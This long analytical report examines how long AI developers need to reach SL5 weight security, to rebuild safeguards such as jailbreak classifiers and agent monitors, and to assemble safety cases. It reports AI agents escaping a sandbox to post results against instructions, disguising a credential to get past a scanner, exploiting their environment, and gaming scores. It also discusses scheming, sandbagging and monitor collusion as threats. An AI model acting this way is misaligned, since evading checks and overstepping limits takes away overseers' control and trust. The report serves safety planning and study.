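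The option also needs upkeep, because vetted employees leave or need rescreening, chips age, and a hall designed for the models of 2026 may be too small for those of 2029. Nevo argues that creating the option does not itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use the tools immediately. This is a good reason to start with designs, pilots and negotiations with chipmakers, which cost little compared with a full-scale facility. It is a weaker reason for a single company to build the facility alone, since the company might pay for it for years and never use it.

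### Problems without a dependable lead time

Some of the work has no schedule because nobody knows how to do it. Staff vetting is the most familiar example. A company can ask its staff to complete a form modelled on the government's own, but it can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a foreign intelligence service. A developer can instead ask for classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers, but it can't predict when it would get them.

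Hostile data is another open problem. Training data, code and even an ordinary prompt can contain hidden material intended to corrupt a model or take control of it. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated tools have screened it, and to have people review whatever the tools flag. According to the draft, the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and a solution will need research breakthroughs.

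RAND avoided this difficulty in 2024 by leaving out measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, and by considering only the theft of weights. The draft also covers sabotage, so it has to deal with poisoned data. A developer that cared only about theft might finish years earlier. It would still face some risk, because a model under an attacker's control could help steal its own weights, although the cap on outgoing data would slow the theft.

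Links between sites are the remaining problem. The draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every connection between facilities, but says even this might not keep a leading state out. It therefore forbids direct network links between enclaves in different buildings. Anything too large for the output cap must travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several data centres. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests carrying training updates between sites once a day.

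The company can use several medium-sized sites if the links between them are safe. Otherwise, it may need one very large site with enough electricity for a whole training run. It must choose its land before researchers have settled whether the links are safe, and a wrong guess could delay it by years.

Builders can estimate construction time from similar projects, but research problems offer no such basis because nobody knows how many steps remain or whether the last one is possible. If researchers have a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem in any given year, the average wait is five years, but there is about a one-in-three chance that the problem will still be unsolved after five. Even this calculation assumes that a solution exists. Allotting 12 months to "solve data screening" therefore gives false precision. A sound schedule should name a fallback for each problem, such as human review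 of far more data or training at a single site, and the burden it would impose.

### Whether SL5 would stop the attacker

Plenty of evidence supports the experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder such an operation. Foreign attackers frequently breach high-security government systems, as IAPS points out, and Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed hidden in critical American networks for months or years. Isolation from the internet doesn't remove the danger. RAND lists ways to attack isolated networks, as well as bribery, extortion and placing an agent among the company's job applicants. It also cites reporting that a Dutch mole helped the American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on Iran.

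Defenders of SL5 have two good replies. First, RAND defines SL5 as protection against most such operations, not all, so a single successful theft would not prove the standard worthless. Second, weights are unusually large. A spy can memorise a formula but not several terabytes of numbers, and a hardware cap on outgoing data works even when nobody has noticed the intruder.

The cap works only while the model is much larger than the useful output that has to leave the enclave. Dean expects frontier models to shrink after early 2027, as AI-driven research makes them more efficient. If he is right, the cap, one of the strongest defences, will weaken at about the time developers need it. The cap also does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the draft combines it with guarded doors and the two-person rule.

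A system that thwarts "most" operations may also not protect a model for long. If it has an 80 per cent chance of defeating each operation and three states attack independently, it has about a 51 per cent chance of defeating all three. SL5 is better understood as a way to delay theft. Thiergart argued similarly in 2025 that no system could contain superhuman AI indefinitely. She also thought that strong security would make attacks much more expensive, even if the industry fell short of its goal.

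Protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them, so a state that fails to steal a model may still learn enough to train its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research insights. Dean forecasts SL5 protection for such secrets in 2028, later than for weights, and only after the company has cut the number of people with access to about 100.

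The public record can't settle the dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But no developer was then known to have SL5 defences, so the absence of known thefts isn't evidence of how well those defences work, and a state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep it secret. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage above every technical measure.

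### Whether developers would accept the cost

Even if SL5 works, a developer might decline to use it. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that separating information strictly, as government programmes commonly do, would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She also asked whether a company could continue to run models for users at SL5.

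The draft answers her question for internal users only. Nothing on the SL5 network is open to the public, so a company that moved its best model there could not sell access to it in the usual way. Thiergart and colleagues expect this restriction to matter less as AI research becomes automated, because a developer will then earn more from using its best model for research than from renting it out. They also allow remote offices and let AI-written experiments run in confined environments outside the enclaves, without the full human review that enclave code needs. These concessions make SL5 more practical than the desert laboratory that Thiergart had warned against.

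A developer whose model can automate research has the most to lose from theft, but it also loses the most from every week its research slows down. Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a breach and fall behind if they pay for protection that their rivals skip. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reflects the same concern. It recommends level 4 security for models that automate machine-learning research and stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend SL5 for a company approaching that point.

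Some evidence suggests that developers at least want the option. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, with a note that being named does not imply endorsement of everything in the document. Helping to design a standard is also much less demanding than working under it.

A company under pressure might also adopt a weaker version and still call it SL5. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings, and lists the value of self-certification among its open questions. Self-certification failed among defence contractors, whose rules were far less demanding. An outside inspection would take more time, and a developer that skipped it could announce SL5 on schedule with serious gaps remaining.

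## How long it takes to retrain or rebuild safeguards

Most safeguards are software, so a developer can usually change them faster than it can secure its weights, which can require ordering chips or building a shielded hall. But changing a safeguard can take from minutes to more than half a year, and testing a new one often takes longer than making it.

### Safeguards in order of speed

Developers can ban accounts and limit access first because the controls already exist. Anthropic, for example, exempts some vetted customers from part of its filtering, but its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says it can switch the filters back on if it finds signs of misuse. Changing the setting should take minutes, though finding the account responsible may take much longer.

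Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that staff can often fix a classifier weakness within one to ten days if the system's overall design stays the same. If an attack exposes a more basic flaw, Anthropic expects to need weeks or months to develop a new defence. Both are planning estimates rather than records of completed repairs.

Retraining the model itself to refuse harmful requests takes longer than retraining a separate classifier, because it changes the weights that also produce every other answer. The retrained model may get worse at unrelated tasks, so the developer has to test it much more widely than a classifier, which can only fail by blocking too much or too little.

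Agents are models that carry out tasks by running code and using other tools. To monitor them, a developer must record long sequences of actions, decide which sequences are dangerous, and have a way to interrupt the agents. Redesigning the systems that agents run in comes last because it can disrupt every research team's work.

| Safeguard | Dated example | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans and access limits | OpenAI's July 2026 halt to frontier models that could run code in its research clusters | Immediate, by OpenAI's account; no timed account ban found |
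| Classifier updates | Anthropic's response plan of May 2025 | Often 1–10 days for an adjustment, weeks to months for a new defence |
| Retrained refusals | An experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, published in August 2026 | About 60 hours to find suitable training data; no timed public release found |
| Monitoring of agents' actions | OpenAI's long-running model, first half of 2026 | Probably weeks; exact dates not published |
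| Redesigned environments | OpenAI's research systems, from July 2026 | Four days for one service; the wider work was unfinished in late August |

The order is only a rough guide. A new kind of classifier can take longer than a small round of retraining, as Anthropic's experience shows.

### Anthropic's classifiers from prototype to deployment

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's restrictions. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone who found one could use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

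*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers to detect harmful content. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with. The chemical weapons list allows the model to explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rewords the examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in other forms. Engineers add harmless material and train the classifier to distinguish it from harmful content.

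This method saves time when a new danger appears, because staff can extend the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. The classifier that reads the model's output estimates at each token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold takes no time and stops more attacks, but it also blocks more innocent users.

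Anthropic tested the prototype for two months, during which 183 active participants tried to make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, so the company could hardly have used it for long.

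For the next version, the team expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used smaller models as classifiers. This version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, though it needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. The improvement is a little smaller than it looks, because this version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader coverage, the improved method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. The new version was also tested with automated attacks rather than another two months of human ones.

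People could try to get past the classifiers in a public challenge, which The Decoder reported would run from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, 339 people succeeded on the first of eight questions, and four succeeded on all eight. Each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50 hours.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet later that February. The model didn't need the stronger ASL-3 protections, but after the launch the company decided to apply them to its next, most advanced model anyway. It put the updated classifiers through another bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and activated them with Claude Opus 4 on May 22. The safeguard half of ASL-3 took about three months from decision to activation, far less than the security half described earlier.

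Three months is closer to the time needed to activate safeguards than the time needed to build them from scratch, because Anthropic had already developed the training method and run the first human tests when it made the decision. The classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first. They were smaller than the ones in the February challenge and had a lower target for false alarms, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to bypass.

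### The successor

Further testing uncovered attacks in which the answer looked harmless unless read alongside the request. The first design used one classifier for requests and another for answers, so neither evaluated the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three revisions that addressed this problem and then the extra computation the solution required.

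The first revision used a single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. It was more robust than the old pair but needed 50 per cent more computing power. In the second, a classifier that needed little computing power screened every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to a larger, better classifier. The third replaced the screening classifier with a probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harmful content in the main model's internal calculations. The probe needs almost no extra computing power because the model has already done those calculations. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

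| Version | Computing cost relative to the old pair | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Refusals in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The biggest gain was in the extra computing power needed, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts at about 1 per cent, down from 23.7 per cent. This also shortens future upgrades, because a company short of chips can immediately switch on a safeguard that needs 1 per cent more computing power, but may have to find more hardware for one that needs 24 per cent more.

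Anthropic also reports that its false refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, compared with the version in the January 2025 paper. Compared with the old pair in the table, the rate fell by only about a third, so Anthropic had probably made most of the improvement before it adopted the new design.

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final version of the redesigned system in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic in which the system's outputs don't affect users. The trial began 193 days after Anthropic activated its first classifiers. Anthropic had written in May that it was already working on improvements, so the redesign probably took more than six months, even for a team that knew the technology well.

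### OpenAI's long-running model

Classifiers of this kind judge a conversation, but an agent that works alone for days can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company ran into this problem with a model it was using internally.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published its results on GitHub. In another case, the model disguised an access credential to get it past a security scanner. Earlier models had usually given up at such barriers.

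OpenAI paused internal access and used the incidents to write new tests. It found that the model tended to forget instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it, and gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI does not say when the pause began, so its length can only be estimated. The company announced the model's first major result, a disproof of a conjecture in geometry, about two months before the July post, and began restoring limited access "several weeks" before the post. If "several" means at least three, limited access had returned by the end of June, and a pause that started after the announcement would have lasted six weeks at most. The pause may have started before the announcement, so six weeks is a plausible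 estimate but not a documented figure.

The test of the new monitor was also fairly light. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, though the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way again. The monitor caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. The result was reasonable grounds to continue with limited internal use, but a public release would need a longer trial.

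### Extending monitoring to every agent with tools

Safeguarding one model is much easier than safeguarding every place where a company runs agents. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were working in an evaluation that lacked some of the company's usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by the time of the report would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Much of the lead time was therefore for connecting an existing safeguard.

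The monitoring relies largely on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its task before it acts. OpenAI plans to extend this monitoring to agents that use tools during training and testing, not just those that serve customers. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 26, 44 days after the worst of the attack ended, the company was already examining the agents' reasoning, tool use and actions more closely. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the company also plans to devote more computing power to this monitoring.

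The 44 days cover only the first part of the extension. In early October 2026 the full extension had no confirmed completion date, so nobody can yet calculate its lead time. It is unclear whether it will reach all tool-using work by December.

Rebuilding safeguards could take a while partly because somebody has to respond to the alerts. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that spotting bad behaviour in one sequence of actions is very different from raising useful alarms across millions. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would have 1,000 false alarms to check each day. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work, or full eight-hour shifts for 21 people.

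OpenAI is aiming for an automated system that alerts staff to severe incidents within 30 minutes. The company expects employees who can't respond quickly enough to pause the activity. The pause matters because an alert is useless if no one acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already warned OpenAI on June 27.

### Patching a failure and removing its cause

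On July 4, heavy activity by the same agents took down an internal service that OpenAI uses to store software packages. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access. That day, the agents found another way to reach the internet through the service. The four-day repair was reasonably fast, but it addressed only the route the agents had been using.

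Part of the cause was the agents' training. OpenAI's investigation found that it had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An agent that has learned to do this will look for another gap when engineers close the first. OpenAI plans to change several stages of training, but the changes may not take full effect until the next training run. The four days therefore don't measure a developer's lead time for retraining.

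The same difference explains why Anthropic gives two such different times for repairing classifiers. For a quick fix, it uses a model to generate many variations on a known jailbreak, then trains the classifier to block them. This works well against similar attacks and less well against different ones. The slower fix required a new design because the old one read requests and answers separately, which was a weakness.

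Patches are still useful even when the underlying weakness remains. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to build a biological weapon would need a model's help over weeks or months, so finding and blocking that person's jailbreak within ten days would interrupt the project. The patch would come too late if the attacker could get everything they needed in an afternoon, and Anthropic says it isn't certain how likely that is.

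### Why checking can take longer than training

A safeguard has to withstand attackers who keep trying, so the people testing it need to try for at least as long. In Anthropic's first test, 183 people spent an average of about 26 hours each. The four people who answered every question in the later public challenge each needed at least 33 hours. Some participants in the first test surely worked much longer than average, but many probably stopped before they had seriously tested the system. Hiring more testers helps only if enough of them will keep working for a week or more.

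The time testers needed to break later versions varied a lot. Cunningham and colleagues report that universal jailbreaks of the old pair of classifiers took 27 hours on average to find, while the only one found for the single classifier took 100. On the final version, testers found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and it didn't work on every question. These figures come from Anthropic's own programme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart also attacked versions of the system. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version, although paid participants had found none, so a developer that tests only through a bounty may stop testing too soon.

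Rare failures make it hard to tell whether a revision has helped. The old pair had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. At that rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 in the 198,000 queries they sent to the final version, but they found one. If the new system were no better than the old one, they would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The final version is probably more robust, but 1,736 hours of testing wasn't enough to be sure.

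False alarms raise a similar problem, because they can be too rare to measure in a small sample. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point increase on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. At the successor's rate of 0.05 per cent, the same sample would contain two or three, too few to guide any adjustment. Anthropic's month of shadow deployment gave it a much larger sample. The company can't safely skip this step, because customers who meet constant false alarms will press it to weaken the safeguard.

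Testers also have to look for problems beyond the one being fixed. Training a model to fix one kind of misbehaviour can worsen another, and the software around a classifier can fail even when the classifier works. In the first bounty, an engineering error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had detected harmful content, a problem that retraining the classifier wouldn't have fixed.

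The developer has to repeat much of this work for its next model. A classifier that reads only text can move from one model to another fairly easily, but the probe, Anthropic's cheapest safeguard, reads a particular model's internal calculations, so engineers must train a new one for each model. Testing also continues after deployment. Anthropic now runs its bounty as a permanent programme, which occasionally includes classifiers it hasn't launched yet.

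### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems are starting to take over some of the work that comes before these tests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains models to correct safety failures with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a larger system on ten kinds of failure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

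For each failure, four agents surveyed existing research. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and, once another model had approved the code, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could build on one another's results, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

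Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

improvement = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would get 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they could not succeed by fixing one and neglecting the others. A separate check rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

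The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, or 8.6 hours excluding the three failures for which no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for side effects.

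The contest was also uneven. The researchers had one attempt and could not see how their methods performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 experiments. A human team with as many attempts would surely have improved on its first idea. Chen and colleagues accept this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is perhaps more informative. Each agent's model fees were about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding the training chips, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200.

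A second experiment came closer to a developer's real task. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through only part of its safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agent had used the same audit to choose its best attempt, which probably inflated the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

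Chen and colleagues also found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result. However, the agents made little effort to hide the cheating, so a company using more capable agents would need more time to check their work.

The main limitation is that these are well-characterised failures, which people have already identified and know how to measure. OpenAI's monitoring problem began with behaviour that its tests had missed, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve until someone wrote a new test. It would also get far fewer attempts at fixing failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. As Anthropic acknowledges, nobody has checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training, so some may be superficial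 fixes.

Even where automation works well, it speeds up only part of an upgrade. Suppose a developer spends six weeks designing and training a safeguard, eight weeks testing it with human attackers and four weeks on a shadow deployment. If AI agents made the first stage 14 times faster, cutting it to three days, the whole upgrade would still take about twelve and a half weeks instead of 18.

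## How long it takes to assemble a credible safety case

Even after a safeguard passes its tests, the developer still needs a safety case showing that the system as a whole is safe enough. Staff can write the document within weeks, but gathering evidence that the safeguards will hold takes months. Nobody knows how long it would take to show that a very capable model is trustworthy without safeguards.

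Developers rarely publish when they started and finished such work, so the times in this table are inferences from the cases and forecasts discussed below.

| Step | Kind of work | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and its context | Writing, plus a decision about acceptable risk | Days or weeks |
| Choose the argument | Writing | Days |
| Show that the model can't do the harm | Testing | Weeks |
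| Show that safeguards prevent the harm | Testing | Months |
| Show that the model is trustworthy | Research, then testing | Unknown |
| Look for what would defeat the argument | Testing and some research | Weeks, plus any repairs |
| Get outside review | Testing and reading | About a week in many recent cases, six weeks to four months in newer pilots |
| Update the case for the next model | Parts of every step above | Weeks or months, for each model |

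### Stating the claim and choosing the argument

A developer begins a safety case by stating its claim and the conditions under which the claim holds. Buhl and colleagues want this part to describe the model, its training, its safeguards and who will have access, and to list the changes that would require a new case. The developer already knows most of this, so its staff can write it down in days.

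Deciding how much risk is acceptable can take longer, because senior managers have to commit to a limit. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. None of the frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after its mitigations, or how to estimate that risk. NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. The three think disaster is the most likely result of creating superintelligence, so they aren't neutral, but their criticism doesn't depend on that view. Without an agreed limit, a team can't say whether its evidence is sufficient.

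The developer then chooses whether to argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, that safeguards prevent it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it. Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rely on incapability, because developers already test for dangerous abilities before release.

The argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm stops working as models improve. OpenAI could no longer make this argument about cyberattacks once it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Capability tests had shown that OpenAI needed a different argument, but they provided little evidence that its safeguards would work. A developer that waits until then to start collecting evidence for the next argument adds months to its lead time.

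### Gathering the evidence

Capability tests usually take weeks at most, because developers have the tests ready and run them on each major model. The results are a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone with better prompts or tools may get more out of it. Developers can leave a margin for this but have to justify its size, and experts disagree about how well existing tests measure dangerous abilities.

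Gathering evidence about safeguards takes longer. A human test as long as Anthropic's first one, followed by a trial on real traffic like the one it ran later, would take three months in total, or more if either revealed a serious weakness.

Gathering this evidence can also delay training. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company was using smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model behaves as people intend (alignment).

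Showing that a model is trustworthy depends on unsolved research, which a company can't reliably schedule even if it hires more researchers. AISI wrote in 2024 that every approach to very capable systems faced significant challenges and rested on open scientific or engineering questions. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can recognise a test and adjust to it. Researchers would then need to understand the model's internal workings or how training shaped its aims, and Buhl and colleagues noted that even developers lacked this understanding.

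OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Alignment becomes more important once a model has wider access in deployment. A safety case for a training run can therefore rest mostly on barriers that engineers know how to test, while a case for release needs more evidence of alignment, which is the hardest kind to get.

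### Looking for what would defeat the case

A team also has to look for facts that would make its argument fail even if every test result were correct. For example, the AI system that monitors a model might collude with it, or the model might have deliberately done badly on a capability test. AISI notes that a failed attack is good evidence for a safeguard only if there is reason to think the attackers were capable and well motivated. The team therefore needs a second, smaller argument that its own search was good enough.

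Rare failures are especially slow to rule out. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a single failure. If each task takes an agent one day, 300 copies of the agent would need 100 days. To show with the same confidence that *p* is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tasks without a failure, which would take the 300 copies about 27 years.

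More computing power would shorten the testing, since 30,000 copies of the model could finish the larger test in 100 days. But it would not help if the test tasks differed from real ones in a way the model could detect. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event below one in ten million. A developer could not come close to showing this by testing alone. It would have to combine tests with reasoning about how an attack might happen and how many separate barriers would have to fail.

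### How long outside evaluators get

Outside review has more published durations than any other step. miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from developers' system cards, which report the tests done on a new model, and from evaluators' own reports. An AI model did the research, with spot checks and corrections, and the list covers only models for which someone disclosed a duration. METR, the evaluator that appears most often, is a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own. SecureBio, another evaluator, tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

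| Model and release | Evaluator | Time stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
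| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. Only the testing of GPT-5 came close to that. METR received its first version of the model on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release, but delivered its preliminary results on August 1, before those 20 days were up.

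Some evaluators have not had enough time to assess a model before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before its launch. Apollo expected to need much longer to develop the necessary experiments, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic could still release the model, but it couldn't cite Apollo's judgement as evidence that the model was safe.

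Investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total after being invited back twice. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings often missed key details, were wrong or were overconfident.

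OpenAI has since agreed to longer reviews. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second review of about eight weeks in early 2027.

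Apollo's assignment shows how much work a few sentences of a safety case can require. Its team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The work will take six people four months, or two person-years, and the claims cover only one kind of danger. Even then, the team might not be able to settle whether the claims are true, because OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security and will choose which employees the assessors may interview.

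Arranging access also takes time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12, 2026, to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI announced the four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 65 days later. Negotiations may not have taken all of that time, but the gap was longer than Transluce's whole pilot. A developer that wants outside review should probably agree on the terms before it has a model to review.

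### A nuclear approval

Reviews in older industries can take years. British nuclear regulators began assessing the EPR, a reactor designed by the French companies EDF and Areva, in 2007 and accepted the design in December 2012. The review took more than five years, even though Britain's nuclear industry had used safety cases since 1965 and the regulators knew what they expected to see.

The five-year EPR review is a poor basis for forecasting AI timelines in some respects. It covered a detailed design for a plant that would run for decades, so five years was a small part of the plant's useful life. A frontier model may be obsolete within months. An AI developer can also run thousands of tests on the actual model, while a reactor developer can't repeatedly melt down a real reactor to test it.

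In other respects the nuclear reviewers had an easier job. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor and can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail. Nobody can yet do the same for the parts of an AI model, which, unlike a reactor, may also behave differently when it is being tested. The comparison mainly suggests that a review of a few days can't provide the kind of assurance a nuclear review does, however experienced the reviewers are.

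### Forecasts for different systems and standards

Published forecasts range from "already feasible" to "unlikely within four years", but they refer to different systems and require different levels of confidence.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases by spelling out the reasoning in their safety frameworks. These would mostly be arguments that the models of the day were too weak to do catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues warned decision-makers not to rely on such cases until the methods had improved, and expected that safety cases for much more capable systems would require research breakthroughs.

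Joshua Clymer, who has written on how to structure safety cases, is more optimistic about current models. He thinks developers could build comprehensive cases now but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. He believes OpenAI and Anthropic could provide high assurance against the risk that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, and he thinks the company could watch the black market for jailbreaks and fix weaknesses before criminals benefited much from them.

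He doesn't expect companies to provide high assurance about dramatically superhuman AI within the next five years. He wrote this after Anthropic published its classifier tests in early 2025, so the five years end in 2030 at the earliest. But he thinks that with a couple of years for careful research, developers could be more than 90 per cent, and perhaps more than 95 per cent, confident that superintelligence was safe.

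Clymer's reasoning relies on a chain of AI systems. Researchers start with a system that they have good reason to trust on a limited range of tasks. That system helps to build and check a slightly more capable one, which does the same for its successor, until the chain reaches superintelligence. If the chain has ten links and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 90 per cent chance. Raising that to 99.75 per cent, a fairly small increase, would require each link to have a 99.975 per cent chance, which means it could fail only one-fortieth as often.

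Greenblatt uses roughly that higher standard. His example of high assurance is an existential risk below 0.25 per cent over a company's lifetime. He gives AI companies less than a 20 per cent chance of making such a case if they build AI that dominates top human experts within four years. He believes the case would need SL5 security, which he doubts any company could achieve in that time without crippling its own research.

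He also considers it hard to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. He gives about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence will be favourable enough to lower his estimate of scheming to around 3 per cent. Even then, the company would need further evidence to reduce the risk about twelvefold. Safeguards that work even against a scheming model might provide a tenfold reduction, but he sees perhaps a 40 per cent chance that this cannot be achieved at an acceptable cost.

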